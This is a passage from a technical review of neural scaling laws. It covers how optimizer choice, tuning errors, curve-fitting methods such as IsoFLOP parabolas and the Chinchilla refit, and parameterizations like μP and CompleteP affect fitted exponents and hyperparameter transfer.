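The case for a different exponent comes mostly from theory. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) trained only the last layer of networks whose other weights were random and fixed. This reduces training to linear regression, where they could imitate each optimizer with a simple formula. On data structured roughly like natural language, loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.31 for the stand-in for Muon, 0.16 for the stand-in for AdamW and 0.12 for plain gradient descent. Their explanation is that plain gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the data first and leaves much of a larger model's capacity unused, while a matrix-based method learns strong and weak patterns at similar rates.

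Tuning could also account for part of this result. Ramani and Jain gave all three methods 2,000 steps at every model size and set the step sizes by formula. If a larger model needs more steps under gradient descent, its curve will flatten because training stopped too early. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* gives contrary evidence from a different simplified model. In that model, the loss follows a single power law during training under plain gradient descent but not under Adam, yet the exponent for data is close to one third for both once training is tuned.

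Optimizers can still change how a network's representations develop as the network grows. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) measured the rank of these representations, roughly the number of independent directions they use. In one part of the data, rank grew with an exponent of at least 0.80 under Muon and at most 0.44 under AdamW at every learning rate that gave reliable results. Tuning the learning rate did not close that gap, but a higher rank does not by itself mean that loss falls faster.

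### An experiment that could settle it

The useful test that needs the least compute would be to repeat Wen and colleagues' Muon run at 1.2 billion parameters and 24 billion tokens with as many trials as AdamW had, including weight decays well below 0.1. Each run takes about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, so 20 runs would take about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A loss near 2.87 would support Qiu and colleagues' explanation, while a loss still near 2.886 would mean that something other than Muon's settings had reduced the gain.

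Testing the exponent requires a wider range of model sizes. Researchers would train AdamW and Muon at several sizes from 130 million to about 4 billion parameters, with an equally thorough search for each optimizer at each size, full learning-rate decay and repeated runs to measure noise. They would need several tokens-per-parameter ratios, because the two optimizers have different optima and the gain may depend on training length. At a fixed ratio, compute would increase a thousandfold across these sizes, enough for a 1.4× gain at the smallest size to disappear by the largest if it kept shrinking at the rate Wen and colleagues found. At 20 tokens per parameter, 20 runs for each optimizer at the largest size would take about 8 × 10^22 FLOP in total, roughly a seventh of Chinchilla's training compute.

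## Re-analyses: telling tuning errors from fitting errors and real curvature

Retraining with better settings, as the proposed Muon experiment would do, is the direct way to find a tuning error, but it wastes compute if the error has another source. A fitted exponent can also be wrong because the curve fitting failed or because the formula has the wrong shape. The exponent may also really change with scale, if the tuned frontier bends. Refitting the same losses correctly removes a curve-fitting error but not a tuning error, because poor tuning makes the losses themselves too high.

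### Parabolas that miss the minimum

Researchers often call the IsoFLOP method, which fits parabolas, "Approach 2" because it was the second approach in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it on noise-free losses simulated from the standard formula. They used five budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP, with 15 model sizes centred exactly on the true optimum. When α and β were equal, the method recovered the optimum perfectly. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, it got the allocation exponent right, but its estimate of the optimal token count was too low at every budget.

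The error arises because an IsoFLOP curve is not a true parabola. Unless α equals β, the loss rises faster on one side of the minimum than on the other, and a symmetric parabola fits best with its lowest point slightly to one side. For 15 evenly spaced sizes, the shift in the natural logarithm of N* is about

(α − β)h²/9,

where h is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the grid extends in each direction. The shift does not depend on the budget, so it multiplies every estimate of N* by the same factor and leaves the slope alone. The web version of the study, Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, lists the resulting errors in the recommended number of tokens at 10^24 FLOP:

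| Model sizes tried, relative to the optimum | α = 0.34, β = 0.28 | α = 0.465, β = 0.155 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 2 times | −0.3% | −1.7% |
| 1/4 to 4 times | −1.3% | −6.5% |
| 1/8 to 8 times | −2.9% | −13.9% |
| 1/16 to 16 times | −5.1% | −23.1% |

Most real experiments fall in the two middle rows. The imbalance in the right-hand column is extreme for text, though some multimodal models come close to it.

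Researchers also have to guess where the optimum is before they choose the model sizes. The exponent is again unaffected if the guess is wrong by the same factor at every budget, but it changes if the error grows with the budget. Czech and colleagues centred the grid on the true optimum at the smallest budget and let the centre drift to three times the optimal token count at the largest. On the more lopsided surface, this made the recommended number of tokens at 10^24 FLOP up to 35% too high. That corresponds to an error of roughly 0.02 in the exponent, far less than the 0.10 that Porian and colleagues removed by shortening the warmup.

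Errors can be larger on real data than in these simulations. Czech and colleagues digitized the IsoFLOP runs behind Llama 3, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, and reproduced Meta's published exponent. At the model's budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the parabolas gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the standard formula. According to the direct fit, a better allocation would reach the same loss with 6.5% less compute. In a simulation with a drifting grid and Llama 3's nearly equal exponents, the waste was only 0.2%. Most of the gap disappeared when Czech and colleagues removed points far from the centre of their curves and budgets whose curves had no clear minimum. But badly tuned runs at one end of a curve can also tilt or flatten it, so filtering does not establish why those points were misleading. Nobody trained the alternative model, so the 6.5% is a difference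 between two fits rather than a measured saving.

The remedy is to fit the whole formula at once while avoiding the usual numerical problems. Once α and β are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares gives their best values exactly. The computer then searches over only two parameters instead of five. In one example, this cut the condition number, the ratio between the steepest and flattest curvature of the fitting error, from about 3.5 × 10^11 to 11. Czech and colleagues compared methods on 9,216 noisy simulated datasets with a drifting grid. The worst error in the allocation exponent was 716% with parabolas, 34% with their method, and 44% with a direct five-parameter fit from many starting points.

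These tests favour direct fitting because the simulated losses came from the formula it assumes. Fitting a parabola over a narrow range doesn't depend on that formula, so it may be safer if the formula is wrong.

### Early stopping and rounding in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit

Direct fitting can also fail, as it did in the paper that introduced it. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to 240 of the 245 runs they had digitized, leaving out five with very few tokens per parameter and unusually high losses. Their allocation exponent was 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. At Chinchilla's budget, their fit implies an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used, while the original constants imply about 70.

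They found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the text, which raises the data term by about 13% at 10^11 tokens, or roughly 0.04 nats. Hoffmann's team had also averaged the fitting error over runs instead of summing it, which made the error so small that their curve-fitting program stopped before reaching the best constants. One of the lead authors confirmed the averaging fault.

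The early stop also explains why the confidence interval that Hoffmann and colleagues gave for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, while the original study had fewer than 500. When Hoffmann and colleagues resampled their data to measure the uncertainty, the fitting program barely moved from its starting point each time.

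The missing digits were the more visible fault but mattered less for allocation. Restoring them closed about 87% of the gap in log-likelihood between the published constants and the refit, and removed most of the obvious pattern in the residuals (the differences between measured and predicted losses). But it moved the allocation exponent by only about 0.005. The full refit changed no training settings, yet it moved the exponent by another 0.056, about half as much as Porian and colleagues' tuning did.

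### A formula in which parameters and data interact

The standard formula adds a penalty for model size to a penalty for limited data, so extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, dropped that assumption by raising the sum to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

This is the standard formula when k = 1. When k is below 1, increasing parameters and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the two separate gains. If the true surface has this interaction and the formula omits it, the residuals form a saddle. They have one sign where N and D are both large or both small, and the opposite sign where one is large and the other small.

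Videau and colleagues tested their formula on Farseer, a published grid of 404 training runs. They sorted the runs into 14 groups by tokens per parameter, held out the eight runs with the most compute in each group, and fitted both the standard formula and their own to the rest. On the 112 held-out runs, the average error was 2.34% for the standard formula and 0.60% for theirs. Fitting a separate power law to each group gave an error of 0.99%, but that method cannot be used to work out how to divide compute between parameters and data.

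The advantage varies with the data. For seven Farseer runs with both more parameters and more tokens than the fitted range, the two formulas had errors of 2.46% and 2.31%, a negligible difference. On Hoffmann and colleagues' original runs, the fitted k was much closer to 1 and they were about equally accurate.

Freezing a setting can also create an interaction between N and D. If the logarithm of the setting's best value moves by s_N per unit of log N and s_D per unit of log D, freezing it adds κ·s_N·s_D to the mixed second derivative of the loss. The interaction that Videau and colleagues measured is mostly negative. A frozen learning rate would add a positive interaction if its best value falls with both parameters and tokens, as in the *ArchSpace* fit, but a negative one if the two trends are opposite. Stronger evidence therefore comes from their own grid of 134 runs, where they used a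 published rule to set the learning rate and batch size for every combination of N and D. There the error on three larger runs, at about 10^22 FLOP, fell from 5.17% to 0.70%. Tuning is unlikely to explain a gap that large, unless the rule fails for very unbalanced runs.

The exponents remain uncertain even when forecasts improve. On the Farseer data, the standard formula has a floor of 0.45 and implies a loss exponent of about 0.13 along the best allocation. The formula with k has a floor of 0.03 and implies about 0.07, so changing the formula nearly halves the exponent without any change in tuning. Videau and colleagues explain that k and the floor trade off against each other because none of the runs comes close to the point where the loss levels off. This is another case of the unstable floors that Lourie and colleagues found.

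### A real bend in the frontier

The exponents may also change with scale even if every run is perfectly tuned. Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature in the best model size, and Zhao and Ren have shown formally how one could separate such a drift from the effect of frozen settings. The definition of N can also cause a bend, as Pearce and Song showed for parameter counts that exclude embeddings.

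The best ratio of tokens to parameters can change with compute and still follow a straight line on logarithmic axes. Videau and colleagues estimated the slopes of the Farseer loss surface without assuming a formula, and found that the best ratio falls roughly as C^−0.14, which gives an allocation exponent of about 0.57 instead of 0.5. In their own grid the fitted ratio rises with compute, so the direction seems to depend on the data and architecture.

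Curvature in a plot of loss against compute is weak evidence as well, since a frozen recipe also bends the curve upward.

### What studies report about their settings

Readers can check for these problems only if a study gives enough detail. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer surveyed 51 papers on scaling. They found that 45 gave a quantified law and 40 described the training setup, but only 28 described the curve fitting, 19 provided analysis code and 17 released scores or model checkpoints. In their detailed tables, 39 papers described their hyperparameters, nine did not, and the question did not apply to the other three.

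A description doesn't guarantee good tuning. Kaplan and colleagues are among the 39, but they used a nearly fixed recipe. Li and colleagues propose a checklist that covers how researchers chose their settings and whether the settings changed with scale, but they don't report a count of the answers in their survey.

Li and colleagues also measured how much the learning rate matters, using their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They fitted the standard formula to runs with the best rate at each size and token count, to runs that all used a single rate, and to all runs together. Extrapolated to Chinchilla's budget, the fits put the optimal model size anywhere from about 50 billion to 3 trillion parameters. The fit with the lowest error used the single rate that suited the largest models, while the fit closest to Hoffmann and colleagues' law used the one that suited the smallest.

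They concluded that sweeping the learning rate makes a fit less stable, and recommended a fixed rate or one set by a formula. They suspect that their coarse sweep missed the optimum by a different amount each time, which added noise. But a fixed rate can give a smooth fit with the wrong slope. Their sweep also did not reach the tuned frontier, because it used 512 sequences per batch at every model size, about 14 times what Porian and colleagues' rule gives for a 12-million-parameter model. That batch size suits the largest models, so it would make the recommended model size grow too fast.

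### Scoring the methods at 20 times the budget

*ScAn-Bench* (2026) lets researchers compare methods for choosing pilot runs and extrapolating from them. It replaces training with a statistical model of more than 1,000 real runs each for language models and for models that match images to captions. Simulating 100 language-model runs takes 17 seconds on a processor, while training them would take about 3,500 GPU-hours. Each method can use runs up to a maximum budget (10^19 FLOP for language models) and must predict results at 20 times that budget.

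No combination of methods was best for both kinds of system. The standard formula usually predicted the loss better than a simple power law, but the power law was more reliable for predicting the best model size, provided that the pilot runs came from a grid designed to trace the optimum. The model size the formula predicts depends on ratios between its constants, and quite different constants can fit the same losses. This limits the case for replacing parabolas with direct fits. The formula also failed for the image-and-caption models because it relied on C = 6ND, which does not suit them.

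An adaptive search that concentrated on promising configurations found good ones early, but it sampled too narrowly to predict the best model size. Extrapolating each hyperparameter separately gave poor results for the image-and-caption models because it ignored how hyperparameters interact.

The benchmark's scores for grid-based methods combine tuning and extrapolation errors, because those methods hold settings such as the learning rate fixed. Its statistical model also has a typical error of 0.27 in loss on language-model runs outside its training data, so it cannot detect a tuning penalty of a few hundredths unless it is much more accurate near the best settings.

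### A diagnostic procedure

Four checks can narrow down the cause of a suspicious exponent, and it makes sense to start with those that need no new training.

Plotting the residuals against both model size and tokens can help identify the error. A constant offset suggests rounded or unconverged constants, and a saddle suggests that the fit is missing an interaction between model size and tokens. If there is no saddle, a large interaction is unlikely within the range of the data. A second check is to refit with another method and many starting points. If the exponent stays the same, a failure of the curve-fitting program is unlikely. Small residuals do not rule out a tuning error, as the invented example of a frozen recipe showed.

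*Refitting without the smallest runs.* If the exponent stays the same, this rules out a large error confined to the smallest models, such as one from an overlong warmup or an uncounted output layer. If the exponent changes, the cause remains unclear, because real curvature would also change it. The new exponent may also be less accurate than the old one. In the invented example, the true exponent is 0.100. With the recipe tuned at 10^19 FLOP, dropping the smallest run moves the fitted exponent closer to it, from 0.111 to 0.107. With the recipe tuned at 10^17 FLOP, dropping that run moves the exponent further away, from 0.083 to 0.073. Researchers should choose which runs to drop by size or compute, not by loss.

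*Best settings at the edge of the sweep.* If the best learning rate is the highest or lowest one tried, the true optimum may lie outside the range. A best value well inside the range rules that out for the learning rate, but not for settings that nobody varied. The spacing between rates matters less than the range. If rates are a factor of two apart, the one nearest the optimum is off by at most a factor of 1.4, which would raise the loss by only about 0.002 by Fong and colleagues' measurements. The same check applies to the ratio of tokens to parameters. When Li and colleagues kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, their fits put the best ratio at large budgets below 18. When they kept only runs with at least 22, the fits put it above 22.

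*Retuning at two or more budgets* tests whether a frozen recipe distorted the loss exponent. The smallest and largest pilot budgets are the most informative. If retuning lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at both, the frozen recipe was poor but did not distort the exponent. If retuning lowers the reducible loss by 8% at 10^17 FLOP and not at all at 10^19, the exponent between those budgets falls by about 0.018. If a thorough search finds no improvement at either budget, the frozen recipe is unlikely to have distorted the exponent.

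Checking the allocation exponent takes more runs, because it can be wrong even when the best model at each budget is well tuned. Retuning a smaller and a larger model at each budget as well shows whether the minimum of the IsoFLOP curve moves. Detecting real curvature takes at least three budgets, since two points always lie on a straight line.

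## Parameterizations that keep the best settings fixed as models grow

Researchers can retune a recipe at several pilot budgets, but rarely at the budget of the final run. One family of remedies tries to make that retuning unnecessary by using a set of rules, called a *parameterization*, to convert each setting's base value to other model sizes. The rules are designed to keep the best base value the same at every size, so researchers can tune a small proxy model and copy its base values to the large one. If the rules work perfectly, the drift s in the penalty ½κs²x² is zero, and a recipe tuned at one budget suits all the others.

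### Deriving the width rule

The best-known example is the maximal update parameterization, or μP. It concerns width, the number of values in the vector that represents each token inside the network. Its central requirement is that each training step change every layer's output by an amount that does not depend on width.

A hidden layer computes each output h_i by multiplying d_in inputs x_j by weights W_ij and adding the products. A change in the weights therefore changes the output by

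Δh_i = Σ_j ΔW_ij x_j.

For a single training example, the gradient for W_ij is δ_i x_j, where δ_i measures how strongly h_i affects the loss. Adam divides each gradient entry by its typical recent size, so every entry of its first update has a size of about η, the learning rate, and keeps only the gradient's sign:

ΔW_ij = −η sign(δ_i) sign(x_j).

Multiplying by x_j turns sign(x_j) into |x_j|, which is never negative. All d_in terms therefore push h_i in the same direction, and the total change is

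|Δh_i| = η × d_in × (average |x_j|).

The average does not depend on width, so the learning rate of a hidden layer must fall as 1/d_in.

The initial weights, by contrast, are random, so their products with the inputs mostly cancel, and the sum grows only as the square root of d_in. A very wide network can therefore seem stable before training and become unstable after one step.

Other layers need different rules. The embedding table looks up one row per token instead of summing over the width, so its learning rate stays constant. The output layer sums over the width, so its learning rate falls as 1/width, and μP also gives it smaller initial weights. Attention layers score pairs of tokens by taking the dot product of two vectors, which become correlated during training, so μP divides the scores by the dimension of those vectors instead of its square root.

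Suppose the best learning rate at width 256 is 4 × 10^-3. A network of width 4,096 is 16 times as wide, so its hidden layers should use 2.5 × 10^-4, while its embedding table keeps 4 × 10^-3. The standard parameterization, the default in common software, normally uses one rate for the whole network. Keeping that rate at 4 × 10^-3 makes each step change the hidden layers' outputs 16 times too much, while lowering it to 2.5 × 10^-4 makes the embeddings learn 16 times too slowly. The best single rate therefore changes with width, and it can still perform worse than separate rates.

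### The original transfer experiments

*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) measured how the best learning rate changes with width in small image classifiers. It shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192 under the standard parameterization, but under μP the best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192.

They then tuned small language models and copied the settings to large ones. For BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters, they tried 256 configurations on a 13-million-parameter proxy. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. With the copied settings, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 with an established recipe. Copying settings under the standard parameterization made training diverge.

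Their largest test used the same widths as the example above. They tuned a 40-million-parameter proxy of width 256, then used its settings to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 of width 4,096. Tuning took 7% as much compute as the final run. The validation loss was 1.98, compared with 2.03 when they retrained the model with its original settings. This gap doesn't cleanly measure the value of transfer because the two runs differed in other ways, which Yang and colleagues reported. The retrained model mistakenly used a different way of encoding word positions, and the μP model ran at higher numerical precision because it kept diverging at the lower one.

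The experiments also showed that transfer needed a proxy with some minimum width and training length, for example a width of 256 and 5,000 steps, and that the best initial weight scale did not carry over well between depths. Yang and colleagues listed weight decay among the settings that μP does not transfer, because the right amount of regularization depends on the data as well as the model.

### Adding layers

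Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. More blocks mean more additions, and μP's width rules do not correct for that. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each block's output by L^−α, where L is the number of layers, and compares α = 0.5 with α = 1. It calls the α = 1 version CompleteP.

Both choices can keep the total change in the stream steady, but they differ in what happens inside the blocks. When a training step changes two successive weight matrices in a block, the output changes by a linear part, which comes from each change alone, and a nonlinear part, which comes from the two changes together. The ratio of the nonlinear part to the linear part scales as L^(α−1). This ratio stays constant when α = 1, but when α = 0.5 it shrinks to an eighth of its value as the network grows from 2 to 128 layers. The deep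 network would then learn differently from the shallow one whose settings it uses.

In tests on models with 2 to 128 layers, trained on 300 million tokens, only CompleteP kept the best learning rate stable. At about 1.9 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, CompleteP reached μP's loss with 11.8% less compute for the best-shaped model, which had 32 layers, and 34.4% less for a 179-layer model.

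Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best models were about 100 times as wide as they were deep, a ratio that many developers adopted. Dey and colleagues argue that such comparisons put deep models at a disadvantage by using settings that suited shallow ones. With 1.5 billion parameters outside the vocabulary layers, CompleteP models stayed within 1% of the best loss down to a width-to-depth ratio of 11.8, compared with 38.7 for μP models.

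The choice of α remains in dispute. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec and colleagues at Apple found that settings transferred across depth with either value of α, and that α = 0.5 gave a slightly lower loss for their largest model. They point out that the published CompleteP code used the same value of ε, a small constant in AdamW, for all weights, contrary to the CompleteP paper's recommendation. That may have put α = 0.5 at a disadvantage.

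### Changing the batch size and the length of the run

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derived rules for batch size and training length. They start from the case where noise dominates each update. With learning rate η, the random steps accumulate to a distance of about η√T after T updates. A batch four times as large leaves a quarter as many updates for the same data, so η must double to keep that distance constant. Weight decay with coefficient λ shrinks the parameters by a fraction ηλ per update, so ηλ must quadruple to keep the total shrinkage the same, and λ must therefore double too.

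For a longer run with the same batch size, they divide the learning rate by the square root of the increase in length and lower the weight decay in the same proportion. With all the rules combined, multiplying one dimension by four has these effects:

| Setting | Width × 4 | Batch size × 4 | Training length × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-layer learning rate | ÷ 4 | × 2 | ÷ 2 |
| Embedding learning rate | unchanged | × 2 | ÷ 2 |
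| Hidden-layer weight decay | × 4 | × 2 | ÷ 2 |
| 1 − β1 and 1 − β2 | unchanged | × 4 | ÷ 4 |

These rules keep τ, the fraction of the run over which an update fades, constant for the hidden layers. That suits models trained at a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, since the best τ depends on that ratio.

The correction for training length can be as large as the one for width. In the earlier example, widening the network 16-fold at constant depth multiplies its hidden-layer parameters by 256, so at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, it also trains on 256 times as many tokens. If the batch size stays the same, the square-root rule divides the hidden-layer learning rate by another 16, from 2.5 × 10^-4 to about 1.6 × 10^-5. If the batch size grows 16-fold, the rate falls only to about 6 × 10^-5.

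Experimental results conflict on whether such a large correction is necessary. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that μP transferred the learning rate across widths in a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. But at a fixed width, the best peak rate fell as runs lengthened from 5,000 to 10,000 to 20,000 steps. Qiu and colleagues found that μP alone gave nearly the best loss at 20 tokens per parameter as width grew from 256 to 2,048. This may be because longer runs are less sensitive to the learning rate. Dey and colleagues saw much flatter loss curves at 20 tokens per parameter than in their short runs, although they had also changed the batch size and weight decay.

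Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the full set of rules by tuning a model with 50 million parameters on 1.6 billion tokens and transferring the settings to one with 1.3 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens, which takes about 420 times the compute. At the small scale, a model with global settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match one with separate settings for each type of layer. At the large scale, it needed only about 1.3 times as much. They do not know whether the gain shrank because the transfer was imperfect or because separate settings matter less in large models. They tested only one dataset and only cosine schedules, and warn that the length rule may be wrong for other schedules.

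### Matrix-based optimizers and finite width

The width rule depends on the optimizer. Muon's update UVᵀ has the same strength in every direction, so its effect does not add up over d_in terms as Adam's does. An input vector with entries of size one has length √d_in. UVᵀ can at most preserve that length, so each of the d_out outputs has a typical size of at most √(d_in/d_out). The learning rate should therefore scale as √(d_out/d_in), which is constant for a square hidden layer. Qiu and colleagues derived similar rules for Shampoo and SOAP and tested them at widths from 128 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 192 layers.

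The rules improved transfer for every optimizer, but the best base learning rate still drifted for some. It rose with width in several variants that normalize the average size of the update's entries. This happens because μP is derived by letting the width go to infinity while the batch size and number of steps stay fixed, and in that limit an update contains only a few independent directions. A real batch may contain millions of tokens, far more than the width, so the number of directions can grow with the network. If the average size of the entries is fixed, each direction gets weaker as their number grows, and the layer's output changes too little.

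Qiu and colleagues reduced the drift in two ways, by applying the optimizer separately to fixed-size blocks within each matrix and by rescaling each update by its spectral norm. They still advise caution when width grows more than tenfold in compute-optimal training, where μP may need a fitted correction.

### Other parameterizations transfer too

That caution is based partly on a much larger study, *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), in which Everett, Xiao and colleagues trained tens of thousands of models at 14 widths, from 9.9 million to 26.8 billion parameters. They compared four parameterizations, including μP and the standard one, and used separate learning rates for the embedding, hidden and output layers in each.

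All four parameterizations could transfer settings between model sizes. Under Adam, the best base learning rate scaled as width to the power −0.05 for the standard parameterization and −0.06 for μP. An exponent of −0.06 lowers the best rate by about a quarter over the 128-fold range of widths. Under rules that assumed less alignment between updates and inputs, the exponents were −0.58 to −0.69 for these two parameterizations and a third. If the loss curves equally sharply around the best rate, a drift one-tenth as fast causes one-hundredth of the penalty for keeping the rate fixed.

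The standard parameterization also gave the lowest loss, reaching 2.572 at 26.8 billion parameters, compared with 2.590 for the best μP version. With one global learning rate, the losses were 2.625 and 2.727, respectively. Everett and colleagues therefore object to the original GPT-3 comparison, in which μP had separate, tuned learning rates for different layers and the baseline had a single rate.

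Every model in these main experiments trained for 50,000 steps, or about 6.6 billion tokens, so the small drift exponents apply to growth in width at a fixed training length. The largest model trained on only a quarter of a token per parameter. Additional runs at compute-optimal lengths suggested that the learning rate should fall faster with width than these rules specify.

In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) found that the embedding layer's learning rate matters most among the four differences between μP and a standard parameterization that divides every layer's rate by width. They tested all 16 combinations of these differences. Changing only the embedding rate to match μP made the standard version transfer about as well as μP, and lowering that rate in μP brought back training instabilities. This agrees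 with Everett and colleagues, whose best rule for the standard parameterization also keeps the embedding rate constant as width grows.

Kalra and Barkeshli also measured how safe it is to extrapolate, using a version of Ghosh and colleagues' criterion for fast transfer that lets the curvature change with width. They express the penalty for errors in the learning rate, relative to the remaining loss gap, as a power of width. A negative exponent means these errors matter less in wider models, and the fitted exponent for μP was about −2.6. Adding weight decay made the loss easier to predict, but at a fixed number of tokens per parameter it made transfer less robust to errors in the learning rate.

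### How much of the work weight decay does

The derivation of μP describes the start of training, when the weights are random and each update lines up with the input. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this alignment in Llama-style models of up to a billion parameters and found that it matched the theory only briefly. Because the number of tokens in each batch (about a million) was much larger than the width of the layers (at most 6,144 units), the combined effect of other tokens soon outweighed the part of the update that lines up with any one input.

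After that point, a wide network needs the same *relative* update (the change as a fraction of its current weights) as a narrow one. Weight decay controls this quantity. Under AdamW, updates enlarge the weights and decay shrinks them until the two balance, after which the relative update is proportional to √(ηλ). If μP divides η by 16 and leaves λ unchanged, the relative update in the wide network falls to a quarter, and the best learning rate no longer transfers. Raising λ 16-fold at the same time keeps ηλ, and therefore the relative update, constant. This method is called independent weight decay. In the running example, a weight decay of 0.1 at width 256 would become 1.6 at width 4,096.

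The finding explains some earlier failures. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) found that, with ordinary weight decay, the best learning rate did not transfer from the smallest model to larger ones.

With independent weight decay, μP's learning-rate rule mostly just makes early updates smaller. In a network 16 times as wide, the first relative updates are a sixteenth of what they would be without the rule, but this difference fades as the weights approach equilibrium. Kosson and colleagues largely reproduced the benefit by dropping the rule and adding an exponential warmup. A longer linear warmup did not work as well.

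Qiu and colleagues' result that ηλ should fall as 1/width seems to contradict this because their training runs became longer as the models grew. A constant ηλ keeps τ constant when training length and batch size are fixed, but ηλ has to fall to keep τ constant in longer runs. At their scales, the number of tokens grew almost in proportion to width, so the 1/width rule had nearly the same effect as keeping τ constant.

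### A test on 500 billion tokens

In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared μP transfer with a single global learning rate extrapolated from a fitted formula. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each. For transfer, they tuned a 2-billion-parameter proxy and applied μP along with rules for depth, weight decay and training length.

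The fitted global learning rate performed better than the transferred settings at both sizes. After a final 100 billion tokens with a decaying rate, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU with the fitted rate and 42.2% with the transferred settings. On a similar Chinese test, it scored 42.8% and 40.6%.

This is evidence against the rules as a package, not against the width rule in particular. The 4-billion-parameter model was only a wider version of a proxy half its size, so the width correction was small. The training-length rule came from Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who had tested it only with cosine schedules. Zhou and colleagues instead held the learning rate constant after warmup. They also did not sweep the learning rate of the large models, so the results do not show which transferred setting was wrong.

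Their smaller experiments suggest that newer architectures need μP less. With one global learning rate, the models' internal values did not grow out of control as width increased. When they left out the normalization of the query and key vectors, the attention scores grew with width, as Yang and colleagues had described. Using separate learning rates for four groups of layers brought no clear gain. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used the same kind of normalization and found a large gain from separate settings, but they searched over more layer types and included settings besides the learning rate.

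### Which part of the distortion μP removes

μP can remove most of the learning-rate drift that comes from width, and depth rules such as CompleteP can remove most of the part that comes from adding layers. In the earlier notation, they bring s_N, the drift with model size, close to zero and leave s_D, the drift with training tokens, as it was. If model size and tokens contribute equally to the drift along the best allocation, μP halves the total drift and cuts the penalty to a quarter. The fitted loss exponent improves but is not fully corrected.

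The allocation exponent may not improve at all. With s_N at zero, Zhao and Ren's expression for the error becomes

κ(1 − a)s_D² / (K + κs_D²),

which is never negative. Freezing the base learning rate therefore always makes the recommended model size grow too fast, whether the best rate rises or falls with more tokens. Without μP, the two drifts can partly cancel or push the exponent down. For a rough estimate, take the curvature that Fong and colleagues measured and Hoffmann and colleagues' loss surface at 10^19 FLOP. If the best rate falls as tokens to the power −0.32, the exponent comes out about 0.02 too high. If it falls as the square root of the number of tokens, the error is about 0.04.

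A poorly chosen base learning rate has a milder effect. If the best settings don't drift as models grow and the curvature of the loss around them is constant, the mistake adds the same amount to the loss at every size. A fit that estimates the loss floor absorbs that amount into the floor and recovers the correct exponent. If the floor is instead fixed at its known value, the fitted slope is too shallow.

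μP does not correct some other causes of distortion. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction of the Kaplan law, it would not have fixed the uncounted output layer or the overlong warmup, though it might have supplied the right learning rates. When depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters outside the vocabulary layers, N, grows as the cube of width, so a learning rate proportional to 1/width falls as N^−0.33, the same power that Porian and colleagues fitted. The match may be partly coincidence, because their larger models also trained for longer and with larger batches. μP has no rule for choosing the batch size.

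## Fitted rules for settings, and how well large runs were predicted

A second group of remedies uses experiments to find how the best settings change with scale, whereas μP derives this from theory. Researchers sweep the settings on small models, fit a power law to the best values, and extrapolate it to choose the large run's settings. If they also use this power law to choose settings for the pilot runs, each pilot trains near its own best settings, and the scaling law fitted to the pilots should stay close to the tuned frontier.

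### Three fitted rules

The Chinese developer DeepSeek fitted such a rule for its DeepSeek LLM models in 2024, with compute as the only input. With η for the peak learning rate and b for the number of tokens per batch, it reads

η = 0.3188 × C^−0.125

b = 0.292 × C^0.327

DeepSeek fitted the rule to budgets from 10^17 to 2 × 10^19 FLOP and checked it at 10^20. Its 67-billion-parameter model used about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so the rule had to hold over a further 8,000-fold increase in compute. DeepSeek also noticed that the best settings differed slightly between models that used the same compute but split it differently between parameters and tokens.

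Step Law, the rule that Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, proposed, treats parameters and tokens separately:

η = 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307

b = 0.58 × D^0.571

Here N excludes the vocabulary layers. The fit used 1,912 runs, covering seven model sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters and five token counts from 2 billion to 100 billion. The whole study trained about 3,700 models and used nearly a million GPU-hours.

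In *Power Lines*, Bergsma and colleagues combined the two kinds of remedy, taking the learning rate from μP and fitting rules for weight decay and batch size. Their weight-decay rule uses τ, the fraction of the run over which an update fades. The best τ scales as tokens per parameter to the power −0.52, and the weight decay follows from λ = b/(ηDτ). The best batch size, which gives the lowest loss for a given N and D, rises roughly as D^0.38. The critical batch size, which they define as the one that needs twice the minimum number of tokens to reach a given loss, rises as D^0.46, and neither batch size depends on model size.

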